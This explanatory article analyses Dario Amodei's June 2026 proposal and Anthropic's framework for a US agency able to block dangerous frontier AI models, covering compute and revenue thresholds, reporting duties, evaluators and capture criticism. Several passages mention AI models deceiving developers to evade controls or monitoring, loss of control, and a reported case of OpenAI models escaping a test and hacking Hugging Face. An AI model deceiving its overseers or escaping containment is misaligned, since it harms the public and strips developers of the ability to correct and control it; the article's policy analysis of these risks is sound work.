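# Amodei's June 2026 proposal for a US regulator that could block dangerous AI models

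## What Amodei proposed and why he moved beyond disclosure rules

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. On 10 June 2026, he called for binding US regulation of the most capable AI models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on his personal website. Developers would have to submit those models to outside testing for four dangers: help with biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of human control over an AI system, and automated research that could worsen the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed policy document, the Advanced AI Framework. Until then, Amodei and his company had mostly backed laws that require developers to disclose their safety practices but let them decide whether to release a model.

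### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model's abilities are hard to know before it has been built and tested, so laws tend to identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. This is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. California's main law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOPs, and Anthropic's framework sets one at 10^25, a tenth of that. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A thief who copies the weights has effectively copied the model, so AI safety proposals include rules on computer security. Deployment means making a model available for use, and internal deployment means making it available only inside the company that built it.

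The framework takes its threshold for harm from SB 53, a disclosure law that California enacted in September 2025. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The threshold is lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests, since 51 serious injuries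 would meet it.

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. When the essay appeared, President Trump was urging Congress to preempt state AI rules, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported, and Anthropic answered that Congress should not do so without passing a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It grew out of the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards.

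### From mandatory tests to disclosure

Three years before the June proposal, Amodei had asked for something close to it. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that new AI models should have to pass safety tests, both during development and before release. He compared the models to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if badly designed. Seven companies had just made voluntary testing commitments to the White House. Amodei wanted legislation that made such tests mandatory for all models and set standards they had to meet before deployment, and he accepted that this might substantially slow AI development. He suggested NIST as the overseer.

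His main worry then was that AI could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the hard-to-find steps in producing one. The models of 2023 filled in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would fill in all of them within two or three years. He also conceded that the science of testing AI was at an early stage, far behind the testing of aircraft.

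A year later that concession had become the core of Anthropic's position on SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety and security protocols, and it would have let the state sue over inadequate protocols before any harm had occurred. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as written. The company argued that best practices were still being researched, so the state might well be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe and would then impose useless work. It cited its own voluntary safety policy, which senior staff, including Amodei, had spent months drafting. The first product launch under that policy still revealed many ambiguities.

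Anthropic wanted deterrence instead of what it called "pre-harm enforcement". Each company would design and publish its own safety plan, and the state would mostly just check that companies had plans and told the truth about them. If a plan fell short of best practices and a catastrophe resulted, the company would share the liability. In the letter, Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the bill's new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, because it worried that the agency's officials would have very wide latitude to act on their own opinions or politics.

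Legislators adopted many of these amendments and rejected others. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. Amodei signed this letter himself. Hank Dempsey, the company's lead on state policy, signed the July letter, but Amodei refers to both as his own in his 2026 essay. In the August letter, Amodei argued that fast progress makes regulation urgent but also hard to write well, because the methods for reducing risk keep changing. At the time he favored adaptable rules, such as outside audits or a duty to have a safety process whose contents the law would not prescribe. He wrote that stricter rules, like those for aerospace, might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in "as little as 2-3 years".

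The bill that Anthropic found too rigid did not let any agency block a model on its own authority. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, defended it as a bare minimum that included no licensing regime and required no permission from a government agency. The closest it came to a blocking power was letting the state attorney general seek a court order before any harm had occurred. Amodei's letter listed this among its concerns, as "a vector for overreach". Anthropic's own 2026 framework includes, as one option, an agency that must go to court for its remedies.

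Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics and industry experts for recommendations, which shaped SB 53. Through 2025 Anthropic supported disclosure rules. In June, as Fortune (2025) recounts, Amodei wrote in the New York Times against a Senate provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. In July, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, and that lying about compliance be illegal. The company called rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Shortly before the law took effect on 1 January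 2026, Anthropic was still praising the flexibility it left to developers. The company also supported disclosure laws in New York and Illinois.

### Why he waited, and what changed

In the June essay, Amodei argues that relying on disclosure was right for those years. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic believed that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or misbehave dangerously on its own. But it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it, and a law written then could easily have imposed the wrong requirements.

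Amodei's evidence again comes from Anthropic's voluntary policy. If a company binds itself to a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, he writes, the items that matter little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A statute would be harder to revise than a company's own policy. Disclosure would provide the evidence for a narrower law later.

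Amodei also gives a political reason. He says most policymakers would not consider anything but a laissez-faire approach, and measures such as disclosure laws and export controls on chips "felt like all that was possible". He does not say how much each reason counted. The first implies that strong rules in 2024 would have been a mistake, while the political reason implies only that they were not achievable. His 2023 testimony, which the essay does not mention, fits the political reason better. The SB 1047 letters fit the first reason, because a bill was moving through a legislature and Anthropic worked to soften it.

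By his account, one of Anthropic's own models ended the waiting. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic decided against a general release and instead gave access to a group of large technology companies and other partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find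 and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

The British government's AI Security Institute provided evidence from outside the company. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation built around industrial equipment.

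A newer version of Mythos overcame that failure before Amodei's essay appeared, clearing all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In November 2025, the institute had estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It lowered that estimate to 4.7 months in February, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend.

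This is strong evidence for Amodei's statement that the risks are now "clearly here" in the case of cyberattacks, but they are only one of the four risks he lists. He extrapolates to the others, writing that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. His record on timing makes this somewhat more credible. The August 2024 letter warned that models could have dangerous abilities in cyber operations and biology in perhaps one to three years, and the cyber abilities arrived in less than two.

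But the same letter also made stricter rules conditional on established best practices, and much less has changed there. Anthropic's framework describes frontier AI evaluation as a young discipline and says there is not yet a mature set of independent evaluators. Amodei is therefore calling for action before there are mature ways to measure a danger that has already become clear. His case depends on a judgment that further delay would do more harm than imperfect rules. The framework makes the same argument at the end, warning that waiting for perfect policy means having none during a critical period.

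### What the essay asked for

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his example of a suitable regulator. His proposal has five elements:

- A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for its level of risk in the four areas.
- The government could block or deter deployment of a model if, in light of that assessment, it found the risks unacceptable. This power would cover the four risks only, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
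- The third party could be a government agency, or a set of private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights to strong security standards, test their own defences regularly and work with the government against major threat actors.
- Developers would have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

The second element is the main departure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the page that introduced the documents, said this authority should go beyond current law and the proposals then in Congress. The limits on it matter just as much to Amodei, who told ABC News in *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way". These limits address the fear that Anthropic voiced in 2024 about California's proposed agency. Axios'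 *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing, accusations that are harder to answer with legal drafting.

Amodei does not regard the five elements as final. He writes that the most powerful systems may, perhaps relatively soon, come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than airplanes, and would then threaten humanity as a whole. Governments might then need more aggressive measures. He gives severe biological risks as an example, because attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders. He does not specify the measures because he thinks designing them now would be as premature as designing the present ones would have been in 2024.

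### What Anthropic published on 10 June

The essay calls the framework a "legislative proposal", but it consists of policy recommendations in ordinary prose and contains no bill text. The framework refers to the body that would enforce the rules only as an "Agency" and does not specify which department would house it. One passage would have "the national AI safety institute or equivalent body" develop tests of cyber capability. That description fits CAISI, but the framework does not propose CAISI or any other body as the regulator. Anthropic offers policymakers several remedies and safeguards for the power to block a model, to combine as they see fit. Statutory text became public only in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had given to congressional offices.

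The essay also covers four policy areas other than the regulation of models. Amodei proposes wage insurance and, if job losses prove lasting, long-term income support; faster approval of drugs that AI helps discover; limits on domestic surveillance and a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons; and a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework, a separate document, covers the first of these areas.

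The second part of the Advanced AI Framework is about society's ability to withstand an attack, whether or not a regulated company's model was involved. On biology, Anthropic recommends that DNA synthesis firms screen orders and customers, and that governments build surveillance systems that can detect unfamiliar pathogens and stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers. On cyber defence, it asks for public money to maintain the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and for engineers to help water utilities, hospitals and school districts that cannot defend themselves. It also wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times the current number of reported software flaws, each in under seven days. The framework offers only directions for further work on loss of control and automated research, such as ways to detect AI systems acting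 outside their developers' control and infrastructure to contain them or shut them down.

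## Which companies and which risks the rules would cover

Amodei's essay mentions a compute threshold but gives no number. The framework supplies one and adds a test of company size. Anthropic would apply the rules to a developer that meets two conditions:

- It develops AI models that take more than 10^25 FLOPs to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

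The rules would cover only companies that meet both a compute condition and a financial one, which can be met through either revenue or research spending. Some press reports treated compute and money as alternatives, which would bring in any firm with one large training run, however small its business. Quartz described the combined test correctly. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the compute condition as the essay does, but omits the financial condition, which would exempt most companies.

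The money test matters because a training run of 10^25 FLOPs is no longer expensive. If a chip carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Staff, data and failed experiments add to that, but a company could still cross the compute threshold for a small fraction of $1 billion.

Both conditions apply to the developer. Anthropic also refers to "covered models" throughout the framework but sets no separate test for them, so it is unclear whether a small model from a large company would count. A statute would have to settle this, and also whether a company "develops" a model when it further trains someone else's, which Anthropic does not specify.

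### Three invented companies

The table applies the test to three imaginary developers. Cedar's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and run the models.

| Company | Largest training run (FLOPs) | AI revenue per year | AI research spending per year | Under the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, an established lab | 2 × 10^26 | $6 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
| Birch, a newcomer with $3 billion from investors | 5 × 10^25 | None | $800 million | No |
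| Cedar, a developer of cheap, capable open-weight models | 2 × 10^25 | $60 million | $150 million | No |

Alder is the kind of company Anthropic meant the rules to cover. Its research spending alone would keep it under them even if it lost all its customers.

The rules would not cover Birch, even though its model used five times the compute threshold, because they count only money a company earns or spends, not money it has in the bank. If Birch spends $1.1 billion on research the following year, the rules will apply to it, even if it still has no revenue. Until then, it could release its model or use it internally with no duty under the framework to test it. The gap might be short, since a company that raises $3 billion usually means to spend it, but a year is a long time in this field. Anthropic also does not define research spending, so the gap would be longer if Birch could book its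 rented computing power as something else.

Cedar could stay outside the rules permanently. It never has to grow, because other people run its models on their own hardware and pay it nothing. It also cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, because the copies are already on other people's machines. Cedar is the furthest of the three companies from meeting the money test, although its mistakes would be the hardest to undo.

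Anthropic draws the line here to cover very large developers, based on its "current understanding" of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It assumes that dangerous models need large budgets, which is reasonable for the first model to reach a new level of ability. The assumption may not hold for companies that follow a year or two later if training gets cheaper quickly enough.

### The four risks

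For companies that meet the test, the rules focus on four risks. Anthropic chose these because it thinks frontier models could plausibly enable them in the near term and the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. It expects to adjust the list as understanding improves. The list does not include job losses, surveillance or harm to children who use chatbots.

Biological weapons fit those criteria best. A released pathogen replicates, spreads from person to person and evolves, so a small attack can become a large one without further effort from the attacker. The fear is that a model could supply the expertise that most would-be attackers lack. The proposal lists fewer kinds of weapons than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

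Claude Mythos Preview supplied the evidence for the risk of offensive cyber operations. Models that find software flaws and write code to exploit them make attacks cheaper and less limited by the number of skilled people. Quartz described this category as attacks on critical infrastructure, but Anthropic's wording is not limited to those targets. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, so a high score on a hacking test does not by itself show that releasing a model would do more harm than good. That also depends on who gets access and how good the safeguards are.

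Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop it. The framework's list of reportable incidents includes two examples. One is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A milder case had occurred by August 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked California to toughen a law it had earlier opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

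Automated research and development differs from the other three risks because research does not injure anyone by itself. Anthropic included it because it could "accelerate or amplify" the other three. A model could help someone develop a new weapon sooner by doing biology or security research, or it could do AI research that helps build a successor more capable in all three areas before anyone has learned how to test or control it. Quartz took the category to mean AI that speeds up AI development, while Wheatley took it to mean research in dangerous domains. Anthropic's phrase, research in "key domains", allows either reading, though the framework later calls the risk "AI R&D".

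The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor on its own. This looked more speculative in June than it does now. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves.

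Outsiders have trouble checking how far AI research has been automated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Automated AI research takes place inside a company before any release, so a regulator that looked only at public launches would see it late.

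### How long the compute line would hold

Training compute is only a stand-in for ability, so one way to judge the threshold is by which models it would cover. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN adds that this figure includes training after the initial stage and that many of the models used "considerably less". A threshold of 10^26, like California's, would miss all of these models, while the framework's would cover those that used between 10^25 and 10^26.

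Kaplan said "most", which leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. A threshold at that level might therefore still cover Anthropic but not much of what it sells.

The framework's lower threshold suits the models of 2026 better, but its meaning will change as training methods improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the speed of that improvement by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They worked out how much ability extra compute adds from three families of Llama models, within which only the scale changed and not the training method. They attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given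 level of ability falls about sixfold each year.

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years 10^25 FLOPs will produce as much ability as 10^25 × g^t FLOPs did at the start. The table starts in June 2026. Its low and high rows use two of the separate estimates that Ho and colleagues obtained from the Llama families.

| Efficiency gain per year | What 10^25 FLOPs is worth in June 2027 | What it is worth in June 2028 |
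|---|---|---|
| 4× (Llama 2) | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 6× (central estimate) | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 20× (Llama 3.1) | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^27 |

On the central estimate, a developer that stayed just under the compute threshold in June 2028 could match a model that took 3.6 × 10^26 FLOPs to train two years earlier. A model that took 10^26 FLOPs in June 2026 could be matched below the threshold after about 15 months, in the autumn of 2027. Nesov considers the possibility that Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026, took 3 × 10^26 FLOPs. If so, developers could match it below the threshold after a little under two years.

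These dates are rough. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for the yearly factor, and at a factor of 1 the line would not move. They are also suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, which is much higher than earlier research suggests.

Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOPs and four times as efficient at 10^25. A small developer might therefore gain less than the leading labs from the same discoveries.

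Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the new model some of the stronger model's ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because the final training run does not reflect all the compute behind them. Anthropic does not specify whether the stronger model's compute would count towards the threshold. If not, a distilled model could fall below the threshold and still be far more capable than its FLOP count suggests.

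The estimates also concern general benchmark performance, which may not reflect skill at making weapons. Still, at almost every plausible rate above the bottom of the range, a fixed line at 10^25 would be a poor guide to danger within a few years.

Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall. It proposes that the Agency, the framework's unnamed regulator, review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with advice from industry, academics, other parts of government and civil society. It also suggests that legislators might eventually add a threshold based on what a model can do.

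An annual review is slow when the appropriate compute threshold may fall sixfold between reviews, and Anthropic leaves open whether the Agency could change the thresholds itself. To keep pace with the central estimate, the Agency would have to lower the compute threshold to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOPs after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. Even if it did, the rules would not cover Cedar or any other developer with a modest budget, however dangerous its model, because such developers fail the money test.

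A capability threshold could cover Cedar, but only if it applied regardless of revenue and spending, and Anthropic takes no firm position on that. Someone would also have to test models from companies the rules do not yet cover, since nobody can know beforehand which models are dangerous enough to qualify.

A screening measure that takes few resources to apply would help here. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed it for a related purpose, helping labs pace their own development. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It does not measure what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which includes writing code and solving scientific problems.

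### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or one firm within it, shapes regulation to its own advantage. Critics, including the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, say that Anthropic's proposed rules favor Anthropic itself. The argument is that testing, security and paperwork cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they burden the biggest labs least. Anthropic already publishes a safety policy and reports on its models, so it would have less to change than most of its rivals.

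David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has pressed this point hardest. In October he attacked the draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices, which uses the same 10^25 FLOPs threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, later said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Sacks conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the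 threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOPs of leading models, and the costs would favour companies that can absorb them.

The warning about startups is a weak objection to the framework. A startup that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research would be exempt, whatever it trained. For a company just over the research threshold, even compliance costs of $20 million a year would be about 2% of its research budget. The factor of 100 also looks too large. Four days after Sacks spoke, Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 operations, or less than ten times the compute threshold.

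Sacks has a better point when he says "eventually". AI revenues are likely to grow much faster than inflation, so more companies will pass $500 million. But these would be large businesses, and the rules would cover them only if they also trained big models of their own.

Anthropic's position on liability also fits badly with the charge. It recommends that compliance with the federal rules give a developer no immunity under state law and no presumption in its favour, whereas a company that wanted regulation as a shield would ask for protection from lawsuits in return for compliance. Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under the framework, the largest developers would face both product liability and an approval regime.

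Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. The timing invites suspicion, but the framework would do little to protect Anthropic from these competitors. It would not cover developers like Cedar, wherever they are based. A large Chinese company might meet both conditions, but Anthropic does not explain how an American agency would enforce the rules against a firm that only posts weights online.

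The critics have a stronger case with Birch, a newcomer that spends $1.1 billion on research and earns nothing. An established lab should fear this sort of rival, and Birch would have to meet the same requirements as Alder. If the Agency stopped both from releasing new models, Alder could go on selling its old ones while Birch had nothing to sell. Established companies would also advise the Agency at each annual review and would know more than anyone else about where to draw the lines. None of this shows that Anthropic wrote the framework for its own benefit, and the exemption for smaller companies is evidence that it did not. Even so, the rules could come to protect the leading labs.

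The exemption that addresses Sacks's complaint about small developers also leaves Cedar outside the rules. To cover Cedar, legislators would have to drop the financial test for dangerous models, which would make his complaint much stronger. Anthropic has postponed that choice, but legislators may not be able to do so for long. If Ho and colleagues' central estimate is about right, small developers could match the strongest models of mid-2026 by 2028.

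## What developers would test and publish, and who would check them

A developer covered by the rules would have to test its models for the four risks and publish a summary of the results. Most of its other duties concern what it must document, who can read the documents and how soon. California and New York already require some of these documents. Anthropic presents regular risk reports and regular review by an independent evaluator as going further than those states' laws.

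### What each developer would publish

Each developer would write a safety framework, a public document that explains how it evaluates each risk and decides whether to build or deploy a model. The framework would list the models it covers, the tests and standards the developer relies on, the safeguards it uses, the process for changing the framework, and the corporate officer accountable for carrying it out. The developer would have to follow the framework and certify to the Agency once a year that it had done so, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. But Anthropic sets no minimum level of safety that the framework must promise, so a company with weak rules could follow them and truthfully certify that it had complied.

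A system card covers a single model. It summarises how the developer tested the model, what it can and cannot do, how it behaves, and whether its deployment changes the developer's earlier assessment of risk. A developer would owe one when it deploys a covered model for general access and either of these conditions holds in any of the four risk areas:

- The model is materially more capable than any covered model the developer has deployed before.
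- The model has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier covered model of comparable or greater ability.

The condition about safeguards covers a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but easier to misuse, for example because the developer removed a filter that blocked questions about pathogens.

Both conditions depend on the word "materially", which Anthropic does not define, and the developer would be the first to interpret it. A company that released ten upgrades, each slightly better than the last, might never have to publish a system card for any of them. Because the requirement applies only to "general access", it would not cover internal deployment or a limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview. Elsewhere in the framework, Anthropic describes the duty more broadly, as requiring a card for every release of a covered model or major new capability, so legislators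 would have to choose between the two versions.

At least every six months, a developer would publish a risk report covering every model it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. The report would describe what the models can do in each risk area and what has changed since the last report, including the combined effect of small upgrades. It would also set out threat models, which are specific ways someone could cause harm, such as a novice using a model to make a pathogen. For each area, the developer would estimate how much risk remains with its safeguards in place.

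Under Anthropic's standard for these reports, someone who reads only the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and judge the level of risk much as someone with all the developer's information would. But developers could redact trade secrets, anything that would endanger public safety or security, and anything the law requires them to withhold, as long as they note what kind of material they removed. The redactions in METR's October study of AI research at Anthropic suggest that the standard would be hard to meet, because they leave readers little means of checking METR's conclusions.

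### Incidents, security and penalties

Some events could not wait for the next report. The framework defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- A covered model's weights leave the developer's control without authorisation, or someone deliberately and maliciously alters them.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
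- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer would have to tell the Agency about an incident within 15 days of discovering it or learning facts that would give it a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Relevant federal agencies and national laboratories would also receive the report, but it would be exempt from public records laws, so the public might never learn of the incident. Anthropic proposes no shorter deadline for emergencies, although a thief can copy stolen model weights in far less than 15 days.

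The definition is also narrow. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, blaming the Hugging Face hack on a loss of control at OpenAI. Under the framework, an attack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would probably be reportable only if the model had stolen weights or deceived its developer. To learn from near misses, an agency would need a broader definition.

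Developers would have to secure their model weights, the computers used to train and run their models, their internal development processes, and the access they give to partners. They would have to guard against both insiders and outsiders, with stronger protection where a theft would do more damage. Developers would describe their security programme publicly in general terms and give the Agency details on request. They would also have to run regular penetration tests, in which authorised experts try to break in, and tell the Agency what categories of weakness they found and how much progress they had made in fixing them. Anthropic does not specify a technical standard, such as the class of attacker a developer must withstand. The framework would also create channels for developers to warn the Agency and each other about unauthorised distillation of their models.

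Employees and contractors would have anonymous internal channels for raising concerns about compliance or serious dangers to the public. Developers could not retaliate against people who report in good faith to the Agency or other authorities, or use contracts to prevent such reports. This protection could matter a great deal, because the Agency would otherwise get most of its information from documents the developers wrote.

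The Agency could seek civil penalties from a developer that fails to carry out required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. Intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance would also be illegal. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and scale with global annual revenue, but Anthropic does not suggest a percentage. A 1% penalty would cost Alder, the imaginary established lab with $6 billion in AI revenue, at least $60 million. It would cost Birch nothing, because the newcomer has no revenue and comes under the rules by spending $1.1 billion on research. A statute would need a minimum penalty or a second scale based on spending. Failure to publish system cards or risk reports is not listed as grounds for civil penalties, though it could lead to restrictions on deployment under the framework's options for a blocking power.

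### What an independent evaluator would do

Within six months of the law's enactment, each covered developer would have to begin regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would examine the models, gather information about safeguards and make its own assessment of the four risks. Anthropic would guarantee it three things:

- unredacted versions of the developer's latest risk report and system cards
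- access to the developer's most capable models
- reasonable answers to relevant questions about the models, the safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe.

The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report. It would have to judge whether the report contained enough information, whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and how much they mattered. It would also have to state any disagreement with the report's key claims, especially about the overall level of each risk.

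Evaluators could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, which includes intellectual property, national security matters and details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They could generally publish anything else, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review, such as giving them only two days with a model. Evaluators with access to sensitive versions of a model, such as one without its safeguards, would need security suited to that access, because the model might otherwise be easier to steal from them than from the developer.

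The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the people conducting the review could not have major conflicts of interest. To qualify, evaluators would have to certify their independence, which might mean disclosing their funding, pay, shareholdings, board seats and employment. Anthropic also suggests cooling-off periods between jobs to slow the movement of staff between developers and the bodies that assess them.

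The framework's timing rules are weaker than what Amodei's essay proposes. Amodei models his outside tests on those for airplanes, but the framework ties the evaluator's published review to the risk report, and a developer can release a model before that review. Suppose Alder publishes risk reports on 1 January and 1 July, and releases a much stronger model on 1 February. It must publish a system card for the release, but its own staff write the card. The model need not appear in a risk report until 1 July, and the evaluator's review would come after that. The evaluator might examine the model sooner, since it has access to Alder's most capable models, but it would not have to publish anything about the model before that review. To get what Amodei describes, legislators would have to require a review before release.

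### Evaluator shopping

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". The evaluator also has a reason to be lenient, since a harsh review could lose it the next contract. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms that issued securities also paid for the ratings. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026), a Johns Hopkins professor and a co-founder of Anthropic, cite the agencies' failure as a warning. They note that the agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors.

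Anthropic suggests licensing evaluators, which would keep out unqualified ones, but a developer could still choose the most lenient evaluator with a licence. It also suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria fixed in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, which would make it embarrassing to hire a weak one. But a well-argued review can still miss a danger, and the agencies would need staff skilled enough to notice when one does.

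Agencies could randomly assign highly rated evaluators to companies, particularly when the stakes were high, so that developers couldn't choose their own. Developers could also pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on a single client. Together, these remedies look much stronger than a licence alone. But random assignment requires several evaluators that can do the same work, and there may not be enough of them six months after a law passes.

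### A government tester or a regulated market

Amodei would accept either a government tester or authorised private ones. He calls the private version a "regulatory markets" approach, after an idea that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark first proposed in 2019. In their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, and private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch. Hadfield and Clark want the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency. In theory, the regulators cannot compete on leniency, because each must show the government that its methods achieve the required outcome or lose its licence.

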